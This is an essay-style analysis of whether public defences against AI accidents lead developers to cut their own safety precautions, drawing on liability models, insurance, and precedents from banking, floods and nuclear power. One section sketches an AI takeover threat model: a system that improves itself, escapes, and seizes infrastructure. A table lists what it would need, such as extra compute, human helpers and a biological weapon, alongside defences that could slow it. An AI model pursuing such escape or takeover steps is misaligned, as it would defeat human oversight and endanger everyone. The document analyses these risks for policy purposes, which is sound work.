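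### When a stopped accident still costs the developer

So far we have assumed that a developer pays nothing for an accident that public defences stop. In practice, regulators might suspend its licences, and customers might leave once they learned that its agent had nearly shut down 200 hospitals. Suppose any accident, stopped or not, costs the developer a further $100 billion in lost licences and trust. This is mostly future profit, so the developer can lose it on top of the $100 billion that a court could take.

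Without defences, an accident now costs the developer $200 billion. It accepts a 0.5 per cent chance of one, and the expected harm is $2.5 billion. With defences that stop half of all accidents, the average cost to the developer falls only to $150 billion, because it loses its licences even when an accident is stopped. The chance of an accident rises to 0.67 per cent, and the expected harm falls to $1.67 billion. The developer's weaker precautions offset 33 per cent of the defences' benefit, compared with 100 per cent when a stopped accident cost it nothing.

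This works only if somebody finds out about accidents that did no damage and traces them to the developer. That is often harder than tracing a disaster, and developers have sometimes been slow to tell even the victims of their breakouts.

### What decides the offset

All the results below compare no defences with r = 0.5.

| What the defences do | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
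| Stop half of accidents | 1% → 2% | $5bn → $5bn | 100% |
| Stop half of accidents, with diminishing returns to safety spending | 10% → 14.1% | $50bn → $35.4bn | 41% |
| Stop half of accidents, each of which also costs the developer $100bn in licences and trust | 0.5% → 0.67% | $2.5bn → $1.67bn | 33% |
| Halve the damage of each accident | 1% → 1% | $5bn → $2.5bn | 0% |

The developer responds only to its own losses. Halving the damage doesn't change those losses, so the developer takes the same precautions even though the public is much safer. A government worried that its defences might lead developers to take fewer precautions could therefore favour defences that reduce harm beyond what the developer would have to pay for. If the developer can pay for all the harm, no harm falls outside what it pays for, and both kinds of defence lead it to cut its precautions.

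Apart from the offset, expected harm also depends on how much the developer could lose. With the first curve and defences that stop accidents, expected harm is cL/A however strong the defences are, so doubling A halves it. Rules that make companies hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance have roughly this effect, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that they can also keep out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

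The kind of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, anyone who took due care owes nothing, so being careful gets rid of the whole liability instead of just making it less likely. Shavell showed that this can induce a judgment-proof injurer to take full care when strict liability would not. Suppose courts set due care at $6.2 billion of safety spending, which is the best amount for society when there are no defences. A developer with $200 billion could skip due care and buy only as much safety as suits it, but safety spending and expected damages would then cost it $6.3 billion. It prefers to take due care, and the expected harm is $1 billion. (A developer with only $100 billion would prefer to be negligent.)

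If the state then stops half of all accidents, being negligent costs the $200 billion developer only $5.6 billion, so it no longer takes due care. The chance of an accident rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent and the expected harm rises to $2.5 billion, so the defences have made the public less safe. If courts lowered due care to $5.5 billion, the best amount for society once the defences exist, the developer would take due care again and the expected harm would return to $1 billion.

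The developer's precautions depend on how effective it believes the defences are, and it may be wrong. If it thinks they stop 80 per cent of accidents when they really stop 50 per cent, it lets the chance of an accident rise to 5 per cent. The expected harm is then $12.5 billion, two and a half times what it would be with no defences. If it thinks they stop only 20 per cent, the expected harm is $3.1 billion. So a government that promotes its defences to reassure AI investors, as Britain's did in October, has good reason not to exaggerate them.

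Some safety work would happen even if accidents cost the developer nothing, because customers don't want unreliable products. Suppose customers insist on 4 units of effort, and that this effort also prevents serious accidents. With defences that stop 80 per cent of accidents, the developer would like to cut back to 3 units but can't. The expected harm is $1.8 billion, compared with $5 billion if the developer had cut back. Most of the benefit reaches the public because the developer can drop few of its precautions.

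### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model chooses how much to spend on safety but not whether to release the system. If it could also choose whether to release, defences could increase the expected harm. Releasing the system costs the developer $5.6 billion in safety spending and expected losses without defences, and $4.9 billion with defences that stop half of accidents. A system that would earn $5 billion would therefore be released only with the defences, and the expected harm would rise from zero to $5 billion. Similarly, a levee on an empty flood plain increases losses if nobody would have built there without it. Defences that instead shrink the damage to $100 billion don't cause this problem, since they leave the cost of releasing the system at $5.6 billion.

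A developer might also build a more capable and more dangerous system. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this response risk compensation and distinguishes it from crowding out, the effect modelled above, in which a company does less safety work of its own. In the essay's model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then chooses its AI's capability, C. The chance that no catastrophe occurs is e^(−C/S). The lab's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one, so k measures how much the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe.

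The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. If k is 1, a lab with S = 1 builds nothing, and everyone is safe. If the safety work doubles to S = 2, the lab sets C at 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops to 61 per cent. At S = 4 the chance is 47 per cent. Each increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because the lab responds by building what it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

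This extreme result requires that the lab can always gain more by building something more capable. When it can't, safety work eventually helps. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers have little to gain from reckless flying. The essay concludes that risk compensation is strongest when fear of accidents makes people do far less than they otherwise would.

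A commenter doubted that AI developers were holding back much. The essay's author agreed that this was mostly true while AI was neither very capable nor very dangerous, but thought that restraint could grow as systems became more powerful, and the offset with it. If the commenter is right, public defences would provide nearly all of their expected benefit, because developers already going as fast as they can could not speed up in response.

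A similar effect appears in models of competition between developers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, but each company may use it to build something more powerful and beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. Companies already near the limit of what they can build can't do this, so their systems become safer. Total risk can even increase in the model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

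A race would also make each unit of safety effort more expensive, because time spent on testing lets rivals get ahead. If a unit costs $2 billion instead of $1 billion in the model above, the expected harm doubles to $10 billion, with or without defences that stop accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead holds safety effort fixed and lets labs choose their speed, with each lab bearing only part of the danger its speed adds.

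Liability might not affect a developer's safety decisions at all if the developer can pass the cost on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that supplies an AI model to other firms. Making the supplier liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but also reduces the profits that pay for that investment. In one version, the supplier charges its customers more and nobody's safety spending changes.

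Companies that fear insolvency don't always take too little care. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) explains that precautions can be cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt than for a solvent one, because a court can't take money the company has already spent. The model in this section leaves out this discount, but it is only about 1 per cent when the chance of an accident is 1 per cent. It would matter more for a company that expected an accident.

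The model also assigns a monetary cost to every accident, which makes little sense for an accident that kills everyone. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, because no court could hold anyone to account afterwards and the government couldn't pay either.

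## Where the comparison with banks and floods fails for AI

When the state rescues a bank or gives money to a flooded family, it helps whoever took the risk or lent them money. Public defences against AI mostly help people who have never dealt with the developer. AI developers also differ in other ways from the banks and property owners that economists have studied, and some of the differences weaken moral hazard while others strengthen it.

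### Who gets the protection

A bank gains from a guarantee even if it never fails, because its creditors charge it less. But if government engineers protect a hospital from a runaway AI agent, the developer gains only by avoiding its own losses from the attack. Suppose the attack would do $100 million of damage, and the developer expects to lose $10 million of that in lawsuits and lost business. Stopping the attack is then worth $100 million to the hospital and its patients, but only $10 million to the developer. Moral hazard is therefore weaker, because public defences relieve the developer of only the $10 million loss it was worried about.

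Because an AI accident would mostly harm other people, the developer was not very careful in the first place. An insured family still wants to keep its photographs out of a flood, but Trout notes that people insured against harming others have no such reason to be careful, so he expects moral hazard to be greater among them. The evidence from car insurance doesn't show this. Researchers have found no conclusive difference in accident rates between American states where drivers claim for their injuries from their own insurer and states where they sue whoever caused the crash. But a driver who hits someone is usually in the crash too, whereas an AI company's managers would be far from the harm.

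A law that made developers pay for more of the harm would increase moral hazard, because public defences would then save them more money. This is a poor argument against liability, since in the earlier model expected harm fell when the developer had more to lose, with or without public defences.

### Who prices the danger

In banking, guarantees did the most damage where creditors would otherwise have monitored the bank. With AI, hardly anyone with money at stake watches for possible harm to strangers. A developer's investors care whether the company will fail, but they lose money from a disaster only if courts, customers or regulators make the company pay.

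Insurers could monitor AI developers, but Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. He thinks existing business policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap the payout on any one claim. Brokers expect current policies to cover most of the smaller losses AI has caused so far, such as those from a chatbot's false claims, but insurers have begun to exclude some AI losses.

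Public defences can't weaken private monitoring of AI developers the way guarantees weakened private monitoring of banks, because there is little of it to lose, but they might prevent it from developing. If hospitals expect the government to contain any big attack, they have less reason to buy cover against one, and insurers who don't sell that cover never find out which developers are dangerous. The lack of prices also makes moral hazard harder to detect. Economists could estimate how expected rescues affected banks by looking at their borrowing costs, but no market price would move if a developer cut its testing because it trusted the government's defences.

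### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Floods happen often enough for towns to learn from them, and creditors of American banks changed their minds about rescues after 2008. At the end of 2025, Trout wrote that the AI industry had not yet experienced a major accident. The breakouts of 2026 have given developers some experience, but they have not been through a catastrophe.

Moral hazard may therefore be weaker, as it seems to be among homeowners who ignore flood risk. Trout cites an experiment by Mol and colleagues in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses than for more likely ones, and suggests that such risks may be too small to get people's attention.

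A developer can overrate public defences for years without anything happening to correct the mistake. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, considers responses, carries them out and measures how well they work. It is hard to measure how well a defence works against something that has never happened, and AI may have changed by the time anyone has done so. Zaremba argues that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but have only years to become resilient to AI.

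Inexperience also affects which developers go first. Trout applies the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents the fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If accidents were common, it would soon correct that mistake.

Suppose five developers are considering similar releases, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. They estimate the chance at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent, so they are right on average. Each will release its system if it thinks the chance is below 2 per cent, so only the most optimistic one does. Now suppose the government builds defences that stop half of all disasters, and everyone knows this. The estimates drop to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 per cent, so two developers release. Each release now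 has a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the chance that at least one does is still about 5 per cent. The defences have barely reduced the overall risk, although nobody overrated them and no developer lowered its standards.

### A crackdown instead of a rescue

Officials rescue banks in a crisis because everyone else needs credit, but after an AI disaster they might decide that the country needs less AI. Trout again uses nuclear power as the precedent. The Three Mile Island accident brought public distrust and a regulatory backlash, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. These accidents and the one at Chernobyl also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland.

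A developer that expects a disaster to bring a crackdown has more to lose from the disaster, and money for the victims wouldn't restore its permits. This weakens moral hazard, but the other developers would share the punishment. If a crackdown would cost five equal companies $500 billion in future profits, the careless one would lose $100 billion and have no financial reason to care about the $400 billion its rivals would lose.

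American nuclear operators had this problem too. After Three Mile Island, they saw that they were "hostages of each other", in a phrase Trout quotes. They created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer now covers only the institute's members. Trout thinks this made the industry much safer. But the shared reputation also gave operators a reason to hide their faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI companies have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute.

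Good defences would also make a crackdown less likely. Voters would demand a crackdown if an AI agent shut down 200 hospitals, but they might hardly notice an agent that engineers stopped in an afternoon. After the incidents of 2026, which killed nobody, American officials threatened unspecified penalties. So the fear of a crackdown probably deters developers most from risking disasters that they expect the defences to miss.

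### Losing a race

A developer that spends time on testing can also lose its lead over rivals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a race in which two teams, each hoping to gain wealth or power from its system, take risks that society would consider irresponsible. It adds that a team in a hurry also finds it harder to secure its system against accidental or unauthorised release.

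Competition makes developers fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts. Trout argues that it does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing them wins few customers. In a survey he cites, 70 per cent of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority than it does.

Large future profits give a bank a reason to be careful, but they may not do the same for an AI developer in a race. Suppose three more months of testing would lower a developer's chance of a ruinous accident by 1 percentage point, but also lower its chance of winning the race by 2 points. If winning is worth $100 billion, the testing saves $1 billion and costs $2 billion on average. If winning is worth $1 trillion, it saves $10 billion and costs $20 billion. The developer skips the testing however large its future profits are, because it can lose them by being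 slow as well as by being careless.

This developer would skip the testing with or without public defences, so moral hazard does no harm in its case. A developer under less pressure is more likely to respond to the defences. If the testing lowered its chance of winning by only 0.8 points, it would do the testing when there were no defences. With defences that stop half of all accidents, the testing would be worth only half a point, so it would skip it. Racing makes developers less careful overall, but it probably also weakens moral hazard, because the fiercest competitors have few precautions left to drop.

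### An AI system that takes control

In the worst case, an AI system rapidly improves its own abilities and then seizes control of the computers, factories and weapons that people depend on, so that nobody can switch it off. As Trout notes, a government backstop would not help against a risk to humanity's survival, because the state would fall too. The deposit insurance funds of the farm states couldn't pay either, but their depositors still had a country with courts and other banks.

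The developer's owners and staff would be among the victims of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. If they understand this, a promise of help afterwards gives them no reason to be less careful. At least some of them do. Trout cites a 2023 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

That fear hasn't stopped companies from building more powerful systems, perhaps because they expect someone else to build them anyway. If a company's leaders think a rival's system would have a 10 per cent chance of taking over and their own would have an 8 per cent chance, they may try to build theirs first. They may be trying to save lives, including their own. This reasoning doesn't depend on public defences, so the danger isn't moral hazard.

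Since nobody can gain from a guarantee that will be void, public resilience could add to the risk mainly through mistaken confidence. In the earlier model, a developer that believed public defences would stop nine takeovers in ten would let the chance of an attempt rise tenfold. If the defences stopped none, the chance of losing everything would also rise tenfold. The mistake would be easy to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", and any tests would have used weaker systems than the one attempting the takeover. Unlike a river, an AI system might also look for the weakest part of the defences.

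A developer could also increase the risk of a takeover without overestimating public defences, because the same testing often guards against both small accidents and a takeover. If public defences reduce what a developer loses when its agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the developer may cut the testing that would have shown the agent trying to escape. Conversely, Trout argues that if survivable catastrophes are correlated with existential ones, preventing the survivable kind should make the existential kind less likely.

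Some defences could matter before a takeover was complete, depending on how long it took. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* asks a similar question about criminals, namely how much delay in responding a society can afford. It mostly considers harms that would take days or weeks of work with an AI model, which leaves time to intervene. A system trying to take control might also need weeks to gather what it lacked:

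| What the system might need | Defences that could slow it down |
|---|---|
| More computers to run on | Patched software, and response teams that find and remove copies |
| Money and human helpers | People who can recognise scams and propaganda made by AI |
| Control of power and water | Systems that need a person's approval, and backup supplies |
| A biological weapon | Screening of DNA orders, cleaner indoor air and protective equipment |

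Nobody has tested these defences against an AI system trying to take control. They would be nearly useless against one that took control within hours, and a much more capable system might find ways around them that people haven't thought of. They would also help against ordinary criminals and epidemics, so governments could find them worth building without believing in AI takeovers. But a developer should give them very little weight when judging whether its system could take control.

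### Whether resilience justifies release

Many people who want more resilience believe that some dangerous systems will appear whatever any one developer does. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but that AI has no such bottleneck. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions could give governments only those months, which they should use to prepare.

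Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from cybersecurity, where anyone has for years been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have benefited because they have better access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult. It says that managing cyberthreats after Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, will be crucial preparation for later generations of AI.

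Moral hazard matters less if dangerous systems will come from many places. Suppose ten developers each cause one unit of expected harm, and the government builds defences that stop half of it. If two developers respond by becoming twice as dangerous, the total harm before defences rises from 10 units to 12, and 6 units get through instead of 5. Their carelessness offsets only 20 per cent of the defences' benefit. But if those two developers had caused 8 of the original 10 units, the total would rise to 18, 9 units would get through, and the offset would be 80 per cent. Leading developers may well account for most of the danger, since they decide when new capabilities first appear.

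Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience, unlike restrictions on releases, imposes no costs on AI companies. This is reasonable if a criminal misuses a model that its developer had made as safe as it could. It is harder to defend if the developer was careless, because the public then pays for defences that the developer made necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the American government is good at resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A developer that released a dangerous model because it expected society to adapt would be relying on work that might never be done.

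Even a country with excellent defences can't protect everyone a model might harm. A company that releases a model online usually makes it available in many countries, and an attacker can strike a country where nobody uses the model. Some defences spread easily. A patch for widely used software protects anyone who installs it, and airports around the world adopted similar security checks after 2001. But a country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore power after a cyberattack, and one without good hospitals and sanitation will struggle to contain an epidemic, however good the British biosecurity laboratory is.

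Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm without any defences, 60 in rich countries and 40 in poor ones. Defences stop 80 per cent of the harm in rich countries and none in poor ones. A developer that assumed the same protection everywhere would expect 20 units of harm, but the true figure would be 52. It could be higher still because, as Trout notes, attackers may turn to weaker targets when others improve their security, much as a levee can push water onto neighbouring land. Victims in poor countries are also less likely to be able to sue an American company, so developers have the least financial reason to be careful about harm in the places with the weakest defences.

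## Charging for public cover and leaving losses with the risk-taker

A government that builds defences against AI accidents can still make developers pay for the risks they create. It can charge them before or after an accident. It can also arrange for a developer's owners, its lenders or the rest of the industry to lose money before taxpayers do. Governments have tried all of these on banks, homeowners and companies with dangerous products, with mixed results.

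### Charging by risk

Until 1993, American banks all paid the same rate for deposit insurance. A bank that replaced safe loans with risky ones made its guarantee more valuable, as Merton's formula shows, but paid nothing extra. Congress changed this after more than a thousand savings institutions failed. The rate now depends on supervisors' ratings of the bank and on measures such as how much of its owners' money is at stake. Since 2023, large banks have paid between about 2.5 and 42 cents a year for each $100 of assets that their owners didn't finance. On $100 billion of such assets, that is about $25 million a year for the safest bank and $420 million for the riskiest.

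Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven compared banks in 56 countries using data from the 1990s. They found that deposit insurance led banks to shift risk onto the insurer, but less so where premiums depended on risk, cover had a limit or depositors bore part of the loss. Countries with risk-based premiums may also supervise their banks better, which could explain part of the difference.

Risk-based charges tend to disappear when times are good. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten American banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because the fund had reached its target size and the law then barred it from charging well-rated banks. In those years, banks built up the risks that ruined many of them in 2008.

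Much later, the federal flood insurance programme began pricing each property individually, under a system called Risk Rating 2.0. Premiums depend on features such as the property's distance from water, its height and the cost of rebuilding it. An owner who raises the house, or moves the boiler out of reach of a flood, pays less. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median premium was $689 a year at the end of 2022 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. Congress caps most increases at 18 per cent a year, so a typical owner would reach the full-risk premium in about four years.

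Many owners have cancelled their policies instead, and the programme has lost roughly a tenth of its policies in five years. The new price works as intended if a family that cancels also moves to higher ground, but a family that stays will need disaster relief after the next flood. Charging the right price for optional cover can therefore replace moral hazard with charity hazard.

A charge for public protection would have to be compulsory, because an AI developer that declined to pay would be protected anyway. Government engineers wouldn't check whether the developer had paid before they helped a hospital. The charge would also have to be based on some measure of risk. FEMA can look up a house's elevation and use decades of flood claims to estimate how much each metre reduces expected losses, but nobody has a comparable measure or claims record for AI models.

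### Terrorism and nuclear power

Insurers have faced other risks they couldn't price. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, according to Trout. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

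Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop for insurers. After a large attack, each insurer pays a share of the claims and the government pays most of the rest, up to a national limit of $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance. The government can recover money later by adding a surcharge to commercial policies, but the surcharge is the same percentage whether an insurer covers ten towers in one financial district or shops scattered across Ohio.

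Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) found signs of moral hazard among the insurers, which spread their terrorism risks less widely than risks without such protection. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, credit the backstop with giving insurers the confidence to return to the market, as Congress wanted, though they call it a straight subsidy. A free backstop for AI insurers could create the same moral hazard. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so an insurer that paid nothing for the added risk could easily fill its books with customers of one company, and a single fault would then hurt them all.

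In the 1950s, utilities wouldn't build nuclear reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each operator to buy the $60 million of cover that private insurers could supply. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped everyone's liability at the total, $560 million. In return, operators paid the government a fee based on each plant's power output. Trout points out that this fee could have encouraged operators to be careful about the size of the reactors they designed, but not about anything else.

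Congress began phasing out the government's indemnity in 1975, as the industry became large enough to replace it. Each reactor's owner had to promise to pay up to $5 million after an accident at any American plant. When the 80th reactor received its licence in 1982, those promises came to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they provided $560 million of cover, so the indemnity was no longer needed.

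The amounts have grown since. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident's damages exceeded that, every reactor's owner would owe up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to nearly $16 billion. Trout and colleagues put it at about $13 billion, which matches the maximum charge per reactor before it rose in 2023. No accident has yet drawn on this layer; insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island.

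Beyond those layers, the law caps what the industry owes and provides that Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. This is close to an implicit guarantee written into a statute, since it promises action without specifying how much anyone will get. Losses could far exceed the cap. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, more than ten times what American operators would have to pay.

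Sharing the second layer equally also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents. The owner of a reactor that melts down pays $166 million, about 1 per cent of the layer, the same as the owner of a reactor elsewhere. But it also loses a valuable plant, and the owners have good reason to watch one another, which is partly why they set up their own inspection institute. An AI version with five developers would need $3.2 billion from each to raise the same $16 billion. The largest could afford that, and each would have only four rivals to watch.

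### Making owners and creditors lose first

Bail-in rules keep a bank's losses with the people who financed it. Shareholders lose their money first, then holders of bonds that the bank issued for this purpose, then other creditors. European law adopted this approach after the 2008 crisis, and generally requires investors to absorb losses worth at least 8 per cent of a bank's liabilities before an industry fund can help. If lenders expect the rules to hold, they have a reason to charge risky banks more.

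Two failures in March 2023 tested that expectation. At Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank serving technology start-ups, about 94 per cent of deposits were above the insured limit. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Its shareholders and bondholders bore their losses. But within two days the government had guaranteed every deposit, because firms were about to miss their payrolls and customers were starting to withdraw their money from other banks. Covering the uninsured deposits there and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, cost about $16 billion, which the deposit insurer later collected from other banks, mostly large ones.

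Switzerland had a plan to turn Credit Suisse's debts into shares if the bank failed. The authorities instead arranged over a weekend for its rival UBS to buy it. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, less than half what their shares had been worth on the Friday. The regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, while ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The state also agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, though UBS gave up that guarantee five months later. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that wiping out the bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

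Investors lost a lot of money in both cases, which should make the next bank's owners more careful. Officials did not enforce the rules where they thought doing so would hurt bystanders or spread the panic. Large depositors now have more reason to expect a rescue than they did before 2023.

A government could apply this to AI by announcing that if it has to keep a failing developer's systems running, the shareholders will lose everything. Owners would still risk losing their future profits, which can make even a judgment-proof developer careful. This promise would be easier to keep than a promise to abandon the victims, because few voters would object to shareholders losing their money. It would be harder to keep if officials believed the engineers would leave along with the owners. Bail-in would do less to make lenders watchful than it does in banking, because developers have raised so much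 of their money by selling shares.

### Sending the bill afterwards

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The law made BP, which was in charge of the well, responsible for the clean-up. BP hired and paid most of the workers. The public Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund paid for the work of the Coast Guard and other federal responders, and the government billed BP and its partners for the cost. In 2016 BP settled the main government claims for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion penalty.

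Taxpayers still bore some of the cost, because BP could deduct much of its spending from its taxable income. The recovery also depended on luck. The law capped liability for economic damage, but not for clean-up, at $75 million. BP said it wouldn't rely on the cap, and it was rich enough to keep that promise. A small drilling company would have gone bankrupt, leaving the fund to pay.

Trout thinks that compensation funds like this one cause more moral hazard than any other kind of insurance, because the tax that pays for them is the same for every barrel of oil, however carefully a company drills. He considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The fund's power to bill polluters reduces the problem, though, since the tax mainly has to cover spills by companies that can't pay or that nobody can identify.

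A similar fund could pay for AI emergency teams and then bill the developer, but the bill would have to be much larger than the cost of the response to restore the developer's caution. In the worked model, an accident would cost the developer $100 billion, and the developer let the chance of one rise from 1 to 2 per cent when defences stopped half of all accidents. If the government then charged the developer $1 billion for each accident it stopped, the average cost of an accident to the developer would rise only from $50 billion to $50.5 billion, and the chance would fall only to 1.98 per cent. To bring the chance back to 1 per cent, the bill would have to be the full $100 billion that the defences had saved the developer.

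Investigators also knew immediately whose well was leaking. After an AI breakout, it can take months to find out whose system it was, and a government can't bill the company until it knows.

### A compulsory fee based on experts' estimates

A developer can't be made to pay after a disaster that destroys the company or the courts. Trout (2024) therefore proposes charging developers in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would cover the harms that nobody else can insure. He argues that the government can't credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so it is already the insurer and may as well charge.

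To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was in a yearly survey. Developers know the most about their systems but have a reason to play down the danger. Trout suggests leaving out each developer's answers when calculating its own fee, or paying people for honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

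The method asks each expert for an answer and for a guess about how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group guessed. Suppose 30 per cent of experts say that a particular disaster is more than 1 per cent likely, but the group's average guess was only 20 per cent. That answer is 1.5 times as common as predicted and earns a bonus. The opposite answer, given by 70 per cent when the group expected 80, earns a penalty. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so each expert should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common her honest opinion is. If she thinks most of the others are answering honestly, she does best by being honest too.

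Honest experts can still be wrong. The method pays them for surprising agreement without checking their answers against actual outcomes, which couldn't be done for rare disasters anyway. Nobody can yet say whether a given model has a 1 per cent or a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on what the fee is compared with. Take the developer in the worked model again, which can lose only $100 billion of the $500 billion that an accident would cost. Suppose that a fee replaces its liability and equals some multiple of the true expected harm:

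| Fee | Chance of an accident | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, liability up to $100bn | 1% | $4.6bn | $5bn | $9.6bn |
| One-fifth of the true expected harm | 1% | $4.6bn | $5bn | $9.6bn |
| Half | 0.4% | $5.5bn | $2bn | $7.5bn |
| Exactly right | 0.2% | $6.2bn | $1bn | $7.2bn |
| Twice | 0.1% | $6.9bn | $0.5bn | $7.4bn |
| Ten times | 0.02% | $8.5bn | $0.1bn | $8.6bn |

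A fee that is half or double the right amount leaves society only slightly worse off than a perfect one. In this case, even a fee ten times too high is better than no fee, although a real developer might cancel a useful system rather than pay it. An underestimate makes things worse than the existing system only if it is more than fivefold, because that system already ignores four-fifths of the harm.

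All of this assumes that the fee falls when the developer becomes more careful. If the fee depends only on computing power, a developer that no longer faces liability would gain nothing from testing and would stop unless customers insisted on it. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for being this crude, but he recommends making the AI fee a function of computing power, and in his sample survey question experts are asked how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. Experts could adjust their answers for a developer that tested thoroughly, but only if they knew about the testing. A government that can't observe how careful developers are should therefore keep them liable and charge the fee as well.

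Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, including $12 million of public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the public adds nothing, since the research probably benefits only that developer. Trout says both mechanisms need more testing, and he would punish collusion, which could defeat either of them.

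### A mutual insurer for developers

Trout's later proposal relies on private insurers. He would require the few companies building the most advanced models to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, with no exclusions for them. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that sum, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. The requirement would therefore push developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power, which would cost developers more.

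He would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them, and a company that insures itself has nobody else checking its risks.

Trout has an interest in such a market, as we saw, but critics who agree with him that developers need stronger incentives doubt that insurers can provide them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on the history of cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* to argue that insurers are unlikely to price cover in ways that make developers safer, because it is so hard to judge an individual company's risk.

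Trout replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that crude premiums still help. An insurer that knows only how widely a company deploys its models can charge more for wider deployment, which slows a company that is moving too fast. Such a premium doesn't reward testing, so he expects insurers to make cover depend on certain precautions as well.

His best evidence comes from nuclear power. By 1981, insurers' premiums implied that a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of the accident record found the insurers closer to the truth. This is impressive given how few accidents they had seen, but premiums usually include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may have come closer simply by charging several times what they expected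 to lose.

Cyber insurance has been profitable overall, partly because insurers limited or excluded the worst cases. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their 2017 premiums in claims, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion that year. These profits don't show that insurers charged careless companies more than careful ones, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

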